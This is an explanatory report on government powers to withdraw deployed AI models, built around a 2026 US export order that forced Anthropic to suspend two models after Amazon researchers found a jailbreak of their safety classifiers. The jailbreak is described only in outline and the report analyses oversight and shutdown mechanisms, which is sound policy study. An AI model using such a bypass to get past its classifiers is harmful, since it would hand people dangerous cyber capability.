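# Government-ordered withdrawal of a deployed AI model: how it differs from fines, licensing and training bans

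## What can a government do to an AI system that is already in use?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, that it needed a government licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two models it had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, according to the newsletter article *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

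*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, described the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day. Governments can also fine an AI company, make it apply for a licence, limit how it trains its models, order it to delete one, or make it close a service to some or all of its users. Several of these powers leave a model that is already in use running as before. How far any of them reaches depends on where the model is physically located.

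### Weights, and who holds them

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the weights and the architecture, which is the plan of how those numbers combine, make up the entire working model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it.

The provider is the company that develops a model and offers it to others. A customer is any person or organisation that uses the model, including a firm that builds a product on it. For example, a firm's legal research tool might send each question to Claude and display the answer. The tool's users may not know which model it runs on.

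Most people use hosted models, which stay on servers belonging to the provider or to a cloud company. Users send requests over the internet and receive answers, but never see the weights. Firms that build products use hosted models through an API, a channel by which one program sends requests to another. With an open-weight model, the provider publishes the weights, and anyone can download and run them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, sets out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and APIs, to full publication of weights, training data and code. For a government that wants to stop a model, the important step is the one at which the weights become downloadable.

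When a maker stops selling a program, copies already installed on customers' own machines can keep working. Customers of a hosted AI model have only a connection to it, so if the provider stops answering requests, they have nothing left to run. Webmail and online banking work the same way. Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that Anthropic and OpenAI both favour keeping their frontier models closed, which lets them cut off access to some of the most capable AI systems in the world.

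According to Toh and Jain, after release a host can monitor usage, limit how many requests a user sends, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Updating safeguards matters most from day to day. Users keep finding jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A host can respond by tightening its safety classifiers, the smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. The change covers every user at once. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer do any of these things to that copy.

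Taking down a model's published files helps only a little. Platforms such as Hugging Face can remove a model, and the *International AI Safety Report* counts this as a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined user can find a copy that someone else has kept. A 2024 report on open weights by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to close. Privacy researchers face the same limit. If attacks on a hosted model improve, its provider can tighten controls, retrain the model or withdraw it, but *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) concludes that any assessment of published weights has to rest on evidence gathered before release. A government therefore has to act before publication or accept that its order will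 miss some copies.

### Six powers

A fine takes money from a provider that has broken a rule, but the model stays in use unchanged unless the provider chooses otherwise. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

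A licence is government permission that a company must obtain before an activity such as release or export. The most relevant licences here come from export controls, the US rules on which goods, software and technology may go to foreign countries or foreign persons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. It can write a rule for a whole industry, or it can send one company a private "is informed" letter stating that the company now needs a licence for a given export. An export can also take place without anything leaving the country. If an engineer in a US office shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague at the next desk, the law counts this as an export to the colleague's home country, known as a "deemed export", and the company may need a licence first.

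A training restriction limits the data, computing power or goals that a company may use to build a model. Regulators like computing power as a measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, although Toh and Jain call it a coarse guide to capability and note that the relationship between the two changes as algorithms improve. The thresholds they cite impose duties on companies that cross them but allow training to continue. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Even a training ban would affect only models that do not yet exist.

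A deletion order requires a company to destroy a model or dataset because of how the company built it, for instance from data it had no right to use. A provider that has kept its weights private can comply fully by erasing its copies. If it has published them, the state can enforce the order only against copies it can trace to a holder. Researchers are also working on a less drastic remedy, "unlearning", which aims to remove a particular influence or ability from a trained model. The *International AI Safety Report* discusses unlearning as a way to suppress dangerous knowledge and warns that current methods can fail under pressure and can damage other abilities.

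An access suspension closes a service to a defined group or country, or closes it for a limited time, while the model keeps running or can resume. Its precision depends on what the provider knows about its users. A company can make a fair guess at the country a request comes from, but it usually doesn't know the user's nationality.

Remote disablement means switching a system off at its source, so that it stops working for everyone who depends on it. This is possible only if somebody controls the source. If the weights stay on the provider's disks, the provider can switch the system on again.

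A withdrawal order is any government order that results in a model in service being taken out of use, for some or all users. The definition depends on the order's effect, so it includes orders to suspend access or disable a model, deletion orders against a model in service, and any licence requirement that has the same effect.

### "Withdrawal" and "recall" in the AI Act

European law uses narrower terms, borrowed from the regulation of ordinary products. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines withdrawal as any measure meant to stop "an AI system in the supply chain being made available on the market". Recall applies to a system that deployers already have, and means getting it back to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. For a toaster, withdrawal would mean removing it from shops, while recall would mean getting it back from buyers.

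By that standard the June shutdown was a recall, since people were already using the models. Anthropic used the same word in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), objecting that a narrow jailbreak was no reason for "recalling a commercial model". "Withdrawal order" in the broad sense therefore covers both of the Act's terms. The two terms barely differ for a hosted model, because the provider supplies the service anew with each answer, which makes closing the market and cutting off existing users nearly the same operation. The part of the recall definition about returning a system to its provider does not apply, because a hosted model never left the provider.

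The Act also separates an AI system, the finished product, from the general-purpose model inside it, and Article 3 defines withdrawal and recall only for systems. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Lawyers will presumably apply the definitions for systems to models as well. National authorities hold the power over systems. Under *Article 79*, an authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act must require its operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. Providers of high-risk systems must also act without waiting for an order, and *Article 20* lets them correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. It lists disabling separately from recall, although Article 3 already counts disabling as a form of recall.

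The Act uses "provider" in close to its ordinary sense. "Deployer" is narrower than "customer" because it excludes anyone using a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A firm that builds a model into its own system is a "downstream provider".

### The powers compared

| Power | What it acts on | When it acts | Who carries it out | How fast it bites | Reversible? | What the customer notices |
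|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Money | After a breach | Provider pays | Slowly: findings, a hearing, possibly a court case | Yes, a court can cancel it | Usually nothing |
| Licence | Permission | Normally before release or export; sometimes after | Provider applies, and holds back until it has approval | At once for a product already on sale; otherwise as long as the review takes | Yes, by approval or exemption | A late launch, or sudden loss of access |
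| Training restriction | The making of the model | Before or during training | Developer | Not until the next model | Yes, but lost time stays lost | Nothing at first; later models may come late or be weaker |
| Deletion order | The model or its data | After training | Everyone who holds a copy | As fast as holders comply | Only by training again | The model disappears for good |
| Access suspension | Use by some people, or for some time | After release | Provider, or firms that carry its service | Hours to days | Yes | Those shut out lose the service; others see no change |
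| Remote disablement | Use by everyone | After release | Whoever runs the servers | Minutes to hours | Yes, while someone keeps the weights | The service stops, and so do products built on it |

Only the measures in the last three rows, and a licensing requirement imposed after release, can stop a model that people are already using. These are also the measures that affect customers. Greenberg Traurig warned that the June order could disrupt even companies with only American staff, and that firms whose software automatically adopts a provider's newest model had particular reason to check whether they were affected. Such a firm might have moved to Fable 5 without deciding to. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so many customers could switch to them, though a product tested with one model may behave differently with another.

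### When one power has the effect of another

In practice, the table's categories can overlap. Formally, the order of 12 June was a licence requirement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic must apply for "an individually-validated license" before any export or transfer of the models, a phrase quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government did not order a general public shutdown. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the letter would have worked as a very wide access suspension, covering even foreign nationals living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not do so in time, so the letter worked as remote disablement. The Harvard Law Review essay says the government "effectively withdrew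 a technology globally". Whether letting someone use a hosted model counts as an export is in dispute.

The restrictions were also lifted unevenly. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, but the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For a few days, the same legal instrument shut down one model completely and let selected customers use the other.

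Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can only "request" that a provider recall a general-purpose model, but a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply risks a fine under Article 101. The Commission's power over a running model therefore rests first on fines, and a provider with enough money could, for a time, pay and keep the model running. Anthropic had no such lawful option under the American order. But that order depended on Anthropic being the only company able to turn the models off. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, an identical letter three days later would have shut down Anthropic's own service but left every downloaded copy working.

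## What happened when Washington ordered access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off?

Anthropic published statements on 12 and 30 June 2026, and reporters saw copies of the three letters that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company, dated 12, 26 and 30 June. The dates and terms of the shutdown are therefore fairly well established. The phone calls that led up to it are much harder to reconstruct, because most accounts come from unnamed officials and unnamed people close to Anthropic or Amazon. The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a real chance to avoid the order.

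### The earlier quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Trump administration had been in open conflict since February. US defence agencies had used Claude since 2024 on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had acted without giving it a chance to respond (U.S.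 District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sided with the Pentagon on the second law by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals judges accepted that Anthropic had no bad motive but held that the second law doesn't require one. It was enough that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the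 request on 18 November. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to hear it.

### Testing and release

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its first Mythos model to 12 American technology and financial firms under Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws before attackers can use them. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it could find unknown flaws and combine them into working attacks without human help. The company then expanded the group in consultation with US security agencies.

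That widening also caused friction. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) summarises Washington Post reporting that the administration approved a further list of 111 organisations, many of them foreign, and later learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said the company cut off a global telecommunications firm quickly once the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, the flaw Amazon later found gave officials an opportunity to take a step some of them already wanted.

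Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went on general sale with safety classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation, which means training another model on its answers. When a classifier triggers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic estimated that this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days so that its staff could investigate jailbreaks, and admitted that it lost some goodwill over this rule.

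According to Anthropic, its staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards in the weeks before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that opens a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic said it had warned customers at the launch that narrower jailbreaks existed for every safeguard in the industry, and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually.

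Whether the government also approved the release is less certain. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company had "explicit approval to deploy", and a person close to the company told Reuters much the same. Another Axios story, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), reported a weaker claim from a source close to Anthropic, that the company had told the government about the release date several times and the government did not object. All three statements come from Anthropic's side. Anthropic did not formally need approval. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June had set up a voluntary review of new models and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* pointed out.

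### What Amazon found, and whom it told

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and also sells Anthropic's models through its cloud business. Soon after the launch, Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 and wrote a report on a prompting technique that bypassed its safeguards. According to Anthropic's later summary in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique led the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

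Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the problem, according to Herrera and Nolan. Two people familiar with Amazon told them that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned his researchers' findings to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a scheduled call about something else. The officials urged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because he feared what AI-assisted attacks could do to the financial system. Jassy called Bessent the same day and described the Fable 5 bypass, but also said that the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models worried him.

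Other versions make the warning look less accidental. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reported that a source quoted by Politico said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Axios heard that Amazon called officials on Thursday night specifically to share its report, and that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon has said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. The difference matters for judging the order. If officials commissioned a test, they were already checking Fable 5's safeguards in an organised way two days after its release, rather than reacting to something they happened to hear on a call about another subject.

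### Ninety minutes, then a letter

An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. But a source on Anthropic's side said the company received a call at 1 pm Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Herrera and Nolan also report a 90-minute deadline, which a source told them came without earlier warning, but they say the administration demanded that Anthropic either fix the bypass or remove the models.

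The 90 minutes ran out without an order. The letter arrived nearly three hours later, at 5:21 pm, and the two sides talked for at least part of that time. Nolan, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued on several calls that the bypass was narrow, and that Bessent told him on one call that he was making a bad decision.

The administration's public account came from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology. In a post on X the next day, he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware quoted him as saying the administration then imposed the export control "reluctantly". An Anthropic source gave Axios a conflicting account, saying that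 the company had immediately tried to learn what the threat was so it could deal with it, but that officials would not drop their demand.

Both sides agree that the government asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down and that Anthropic didn't do so until it had a legal order. They disagree about whether a fix would have satisfied the officials. Ninety minutes was not long enough to build one, since Anthropic needed a new classifier and its engineers spent much of the following two weeks working on the problem with government specialists. But pausing the service would not have required that work, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that either a fix or a pause would have prevented the order. Anthropic's complaint that it had no details is weaker than it first appears, because Amazon had told the company about the bypass, and by Friday night Anthropic had read a report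 that it believed was the basis for the order, although the government had described the evidence only verbally.

On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick about the order (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked when the government had first raised its concerns with Anthropic and through what channel, whether it had requested a voluntary pause before issuing the order, and whether it had shown the company its evidence. They asked for answers by 26 June.

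The licence requirement in Lutnick's letter of 12 June took effect at once and had no end date. The letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its legal authority, set out how to apply for a licence, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. Reporters who read the letter differ on how much Lutnick explained. A Bloomberg story carried by News Times said he gave no basis for saying the restrictions were necessary. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said he cited a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Both descriptions can be accurate if Lutnick named a type of risk but offered no evidence for it. Harvard Law Review likewise notes that the letter does not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

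The letter dealt only with foreigners, but one account suggests that Lutnick wanted the models offline for everybody. In *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026), a US official says that Lutnick called Amodei on the president's instructions to warn him that the letter was coming. After reading it, Amodei realised that Anthropic would in effect have to switch the models off and called back, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal. The story rests on one unnamed official, but it agrees with what Anthropic's source said about the 1 pm call, in which the government asked for both models to come down and nationality apparently played no part. If the official is right, the rule about foreign persons was a legal means of shutting the models down for everyone, and Anthropic's inability to check its users' nationality served the government's purpose.

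By about 10 pm users had lost Fable 5. The company had taken less than five hours to comply.

### Did the bypass turn Fable 5 into Mythos 5?

Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*) and accused Anthropic of putting continued sales ahead of safety. The government's underlying claim, as CNN's Gold summarised it in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, was that the jailbreak gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic itself had called those abilities too dangerous for general release, so if the claim was correct, the company had put them on sale to anyone with an account.

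Anthropic denied it from the first evening, 12 June, writing that the technique had revealed a small number of minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. On 30 June it published the results of its comparison tests. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, were among the models that found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Anthropic also tested eight other models on writing code to exploit one of the vulnerabilities, and all eight produced the same demonstration. They were those three, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's small, cheap line, could write the same exploit, the exploit is poor evidence that Fable 5 gave attackers a new capability.

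The company's 12 June statement mentioned minor vulnerabilities but not exploit code. Its 30 June statement mentioned working exploit code, which sounds much more like a weapon than a list of known flaws does and may be what Sacks had in mind.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake in the outcome, but its reading has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic gave it to her, and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a system ordinarily ask, and that defenders need models to answer them. More than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter dated 14 June asking the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity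 Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. They did not need to have read Amazon's report to sign, so Moussouris's opinion is more useful evidence on the technical point.

An administration official rejected the comparison with other models, telling Axios that they posed no comparable threat because they did not reach the level Mythos had set. On this view, the particular flaws in Amazon's report hardly matter. Officials were worried that somebody had got past the safeguards of an exceptionally capable model. Anthropic's tests don't fully resolve that worry, because they show only that weaker models could match what Amazon had obtained. A technique that gets an easy task past a classifier might also work for a hard one, and finding out would require testing it.

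Anthropic's reply depends on how its classifiers work. They are set to block dangerous requests along with many that are very probably harmless, which leaves what Anthropic calls a safety margin around the tasks it really wants to prevent. A jailbreak can therefore get the model to do something the classifier should have stopped without coming near those tasks. Anthropic says that Amazon's technique did this, producing only routine defensive work and none of the abilities specific to Mythos. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, which would make harmless breaches of this kind more likely.

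A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests, which could settle the point, but the published account contains no findings from them. Officials may also have been alarmed because, Semafor reported, they suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. According to Nolan, Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised the matter with the company. Until somebody produces that evidence, Anthropic has the stronger technical argument about what Amazon's report showed. It is still unclear how much further the technique could have gone.

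The Pentagon quarrel also affected how people interpreted the order. Sacks denied any connection between the two, but Hegseth celebrated the export control on social media as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on one company or extreme caution about national security. Neither Hegseth's satisfaction nor the reported lack of plans to restrict other companies' models proves that Lutnick acted out of hostility. Officials had believed since April that Mythos was in a class of its own, which would also explain why they singled out Anthropic.

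### Two weeks of talks

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce Department officials the next day. Herrera and Nolan report that these talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. Many specialists in AI security think no developer can currently build such safeguards, and Anthropic had said the same about its own product. By Thursday 18 June, Politico had reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint method for judging when a jailbreak is serious. Anthropic later turned this proposal into a draft severity scale.

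The fullest account of the negotiations comes from the US official who spoke to Axios, so it gives only one side. The official said that Anthropic arrived wanting to prove it had already resolved the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, found the company's first changes insufficient, and Anthropic made more. Tom Brown, a co-founder, went through the model's behaviour in detail with government specialists, although another source insisted that Amodei never stepped aside. The heads of the various agencies then approved the changes one by one.

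The main result was a new safety classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says it blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the safeguards would hold up against a different one. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier more often stops harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and it sends those requests to Opus 4.8 as well. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit in question, so the change took a modest ability away from Fable 5's users and left it freely available elsewhere, including from a Chinese model.

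CAISI's view is hard to determine. Anthropic wrote that the centre's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with the US official's account that CAISI helped to send Anthropic back for further fixes. Neither account comes from CAISI directly, and both could be true, since researchers can think safeguards are very good and still want a particular weakness fixed. But if CAISI did think highly of the safeguards that Fable 5 had on 9 June, its view counts against the decision to shut the model down three days later.

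### Three letters and a return

On Friday 26 June Lutnick wrote again, this time to Brown. He had concluded that adequate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. An annex to the letter listed the partners, which numbered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Axios reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed.

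Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 even though it had fewer safeguards, which makes sense if the government's main concern was who could use the models. Officials could approve Mythos 5's short list of customers by name, but anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so its release depended entirely on how well its safeguards worked. Anthropic had used the same reasoning in April, when it gave the first Mythos only to a small group it had chosen.

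Lutnick's third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) quotes it as saying that a licence is "no longer required" to export or transfer them, including to foreign persons inside the United States. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), citing a copy of the letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had promised in return to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is notable because an executive order had disclaimed mandatory licensing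 four weeks earlier.

Anthropic's list of commitments was longer. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it offered designated government partners early access to the model and its safeguards before general release, with Anthropic staff on hand during testing. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments partly extended work it had done with the government for nearly two years. Anthropic called them voluntary steps toward rules that should be written into regulation and applied equally to all developers.

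Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on Wednesday 1 July and was due back on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as soon as possible. Customers had used it for three days in June before losing access for almost nineteen days. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. At the end of June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it to the rest of its Glasswing partners, including those abroad. On 3 July, Axios reported that nobody could yet say when or how allied countries would get the models.

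## How is a running model switched off, and what stays out of reach?

Anthropic carried out the June shutdown itself, and no official accessed a server. Every request to a hosted model passes through machines that the provider or a cloud company controls, and that company can refuse it at several points. At some points it can block a single user or one kind of request, while at others it can only block everyone.

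### From login to reply

To open an account to use Fable 5, a person gives an email address and fills in a form, according to a critique of the June order by the think tank R Street Institute. The provider also sees the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and collects billing details from paying customers. It can close a single account in minutes without anyone else noticing, though the same person can often come back with a new email address.

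The next place to cut off access is the login. A person logs in with a password or through an employer's login system, while a program sends an API key, a secret code that identifies which customer to bill. Either the provider or the customer can cancel a key, and a program that depends on it soon stops getting answers. A firm that sells a product built on Claude will usually send all its users' questions under its own key, so Anthropic can cut off the firm but not one of its users.

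The request then reaches a gateway, software that checks the login, counts the customer's usage and reads which model the request names. A provider can change the gateway's settings to refuse one model to everybody, turn away requests from certain countries, or accept fewer requests per hour. These changes take effect quickly, so the gateway is the obvious place to withdraw a model. Anthropic did not say in its announcements where it blocked access on 12 June, but a block at the gateway would be consistent with its other models continuing to work normally.

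A safety classifier then checks the request, and may also check the answer as the model produces it. This is the only stage where the provider can restrict the model by subject, for example by blocking exploit code for everyone while still allowing spreadsheet work. A provider can make an existing classifier stricter fairly quickly, but training it to recognise something new takes longer. Anthropic's classifier against the Amazon technique took about two weeks of work with the government.

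The servers hold the weights in the memory of specialised chips and generate the answer. Whoever runs the servers can unload the model, and nobody can use that copy until someone loads it again. Cutting the power is cruder because it may also stop other models and other companies' work in the same building. The answer reaches the engineer a few words at a time, so the provider can stop it partway, but whatever has already arrived stays on the engineer's machine.

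Many customers buy Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud and never use Anthropic's own gateway. The cloud company holds the account, checks the login and sends the bill, so Anthropic needed these companies to act too. Anthropic posted its own notice of the suspension at about 8:50 pm Eastern time, three and a half hours after the letter arrived, according to the outage log in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's notice followed at 9:26 pm. Amazon wrote that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions", as quoted in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The website The State of AI reports that Microsoft's services lost the models in the same way.

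Lutnick's letter to Anthropic also affected firms that had never dealt directly with either of them. Netlify, a web-hosting company that passes its customers' requests on to Claude, posted a warning at 4:25 the next morning that calls to Fable 5 were failing. It closed the notice on 15 June, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026), more than two weeks before the model came back.

What these customers got in place of Fable 5 depended on their software. Anthropic already had a fallback, since it sent requests that Fable 5's classifiers blocked to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The State of AI says that on the night of the shutdown, running sessions broke off with errors, while new requests went to a weaker model. Requests from Netlify's customers failed instead. A chat application can switch its users to another model by default, but a program that requests Fable 5 by name gets an error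 unless its developers have specified a fallback. Greenberg Traurig also advised companies to look for model aliases, which are general names, such as "latest", that the provider can point at a different model without the customer changing any code.

### Slowing, suspending and shutting down

Throttling keeps the model in service but limits how much anyone can use it. Providers do this constantly for commercial reasons. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic let many subscribers spend at most half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week. A government might throttle a model to slow an attack that relies on thousands of automated requests, but this does little when a single answer is dangerous. A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security "shut down or throttle" dangerous models, according to OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch'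 Legislation* (2026).

A provider can cut off particular users, as Anthropic did when the government objected to a telecommunications firm with access to Mythos. This works well when the provider knows who its customers are. An access suspension cuts off a whole group or country, and a full shutdown, or remote disablement, cuts off everybody.

A model may keep running after the public loses access to it. Between 12 and 30 June, government specialists tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards, which required a working copy. Anthropic kept the weights and a small number of people kept using the model while the public could not, so Fable 5 could return the day after Lutnick lifted the controls.

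### Why a rule about nationality shut out everybody

As written, Lutnick's order allowed Americans in the United States to keep using both models, but Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A provider can see roughly where a request comes from, which bank issued the card and, for business customers, which company the user logs in through, but none of these reveals citizenship. A French citizen who lives in Boston may have a Boston IP address, an American card and an American employer. Users can also easily fake their location with a VPN, which relays their traffic through another country.

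Suppose a provider has 200 million accounts, 150 million of them belonging to foreigners, and a test that correctly sorts users into foreign and American 99% of the time. The test would misclassify 2 million people, so about 1.5 million foreigners would keep their access and about 500,000 Americans would lose theirs. A test that is right 99.99% of the time would still misclassify 20,000 people.

If the provider demands stronger evidence before it treats someone as American, fewer foreigners get through, but more Americans lose access. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties for letting foreigners in and none for locking Americans out, so a company in that position will keep tightening the test. Only blocking everyone is certain to keep out every foreigner. Anthropic had no such test, so it went straight to blocking everyone.

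R Street slightly overstates the difficulty when it calls compliance "completely impossible". Anthropic could have closed both models, asked users for proof of citizenship and readmitted Americans as their documents cleared. Identity checks for AI services already exist. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued ID before they could use some of its models through the API, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. But as an analyst pointed out in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* (2025), OpenAI checks the organisation and not each person who uses its account. Many identity documents also don't prove citizenship, including most ordinary American driving licences. Checking passports for a large share of Anthropic's users would have taken far longer than one evening.

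The order's wording made it harder to sort users. Anthropic told customers that the order covered every "foreign national". The letter, quoted in a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, required a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Some ordinary users would be covered under one description but not the other.

| User | What the provider can see | Under Anthropic's description | Under the letter's wording | What a block on foreign IP addresses would do |
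|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign engineer abroad | A foreign IP address, perhaps an American company login | Barred | Barred | Block, unless the connection runs through the US |
| US citizen abroad | A foreign IP address, often an American card | Allowed | Barred, because of the destination | Block |
| Permanent resident in the US | An American IP address and card | Barred | Normally allowed, since export rules don't usually count permanent residents as foreign persons | Admit |
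| Foreign employee of the provider, in the US on a work visa | A full personnel file | Barred | Barred | Admit |
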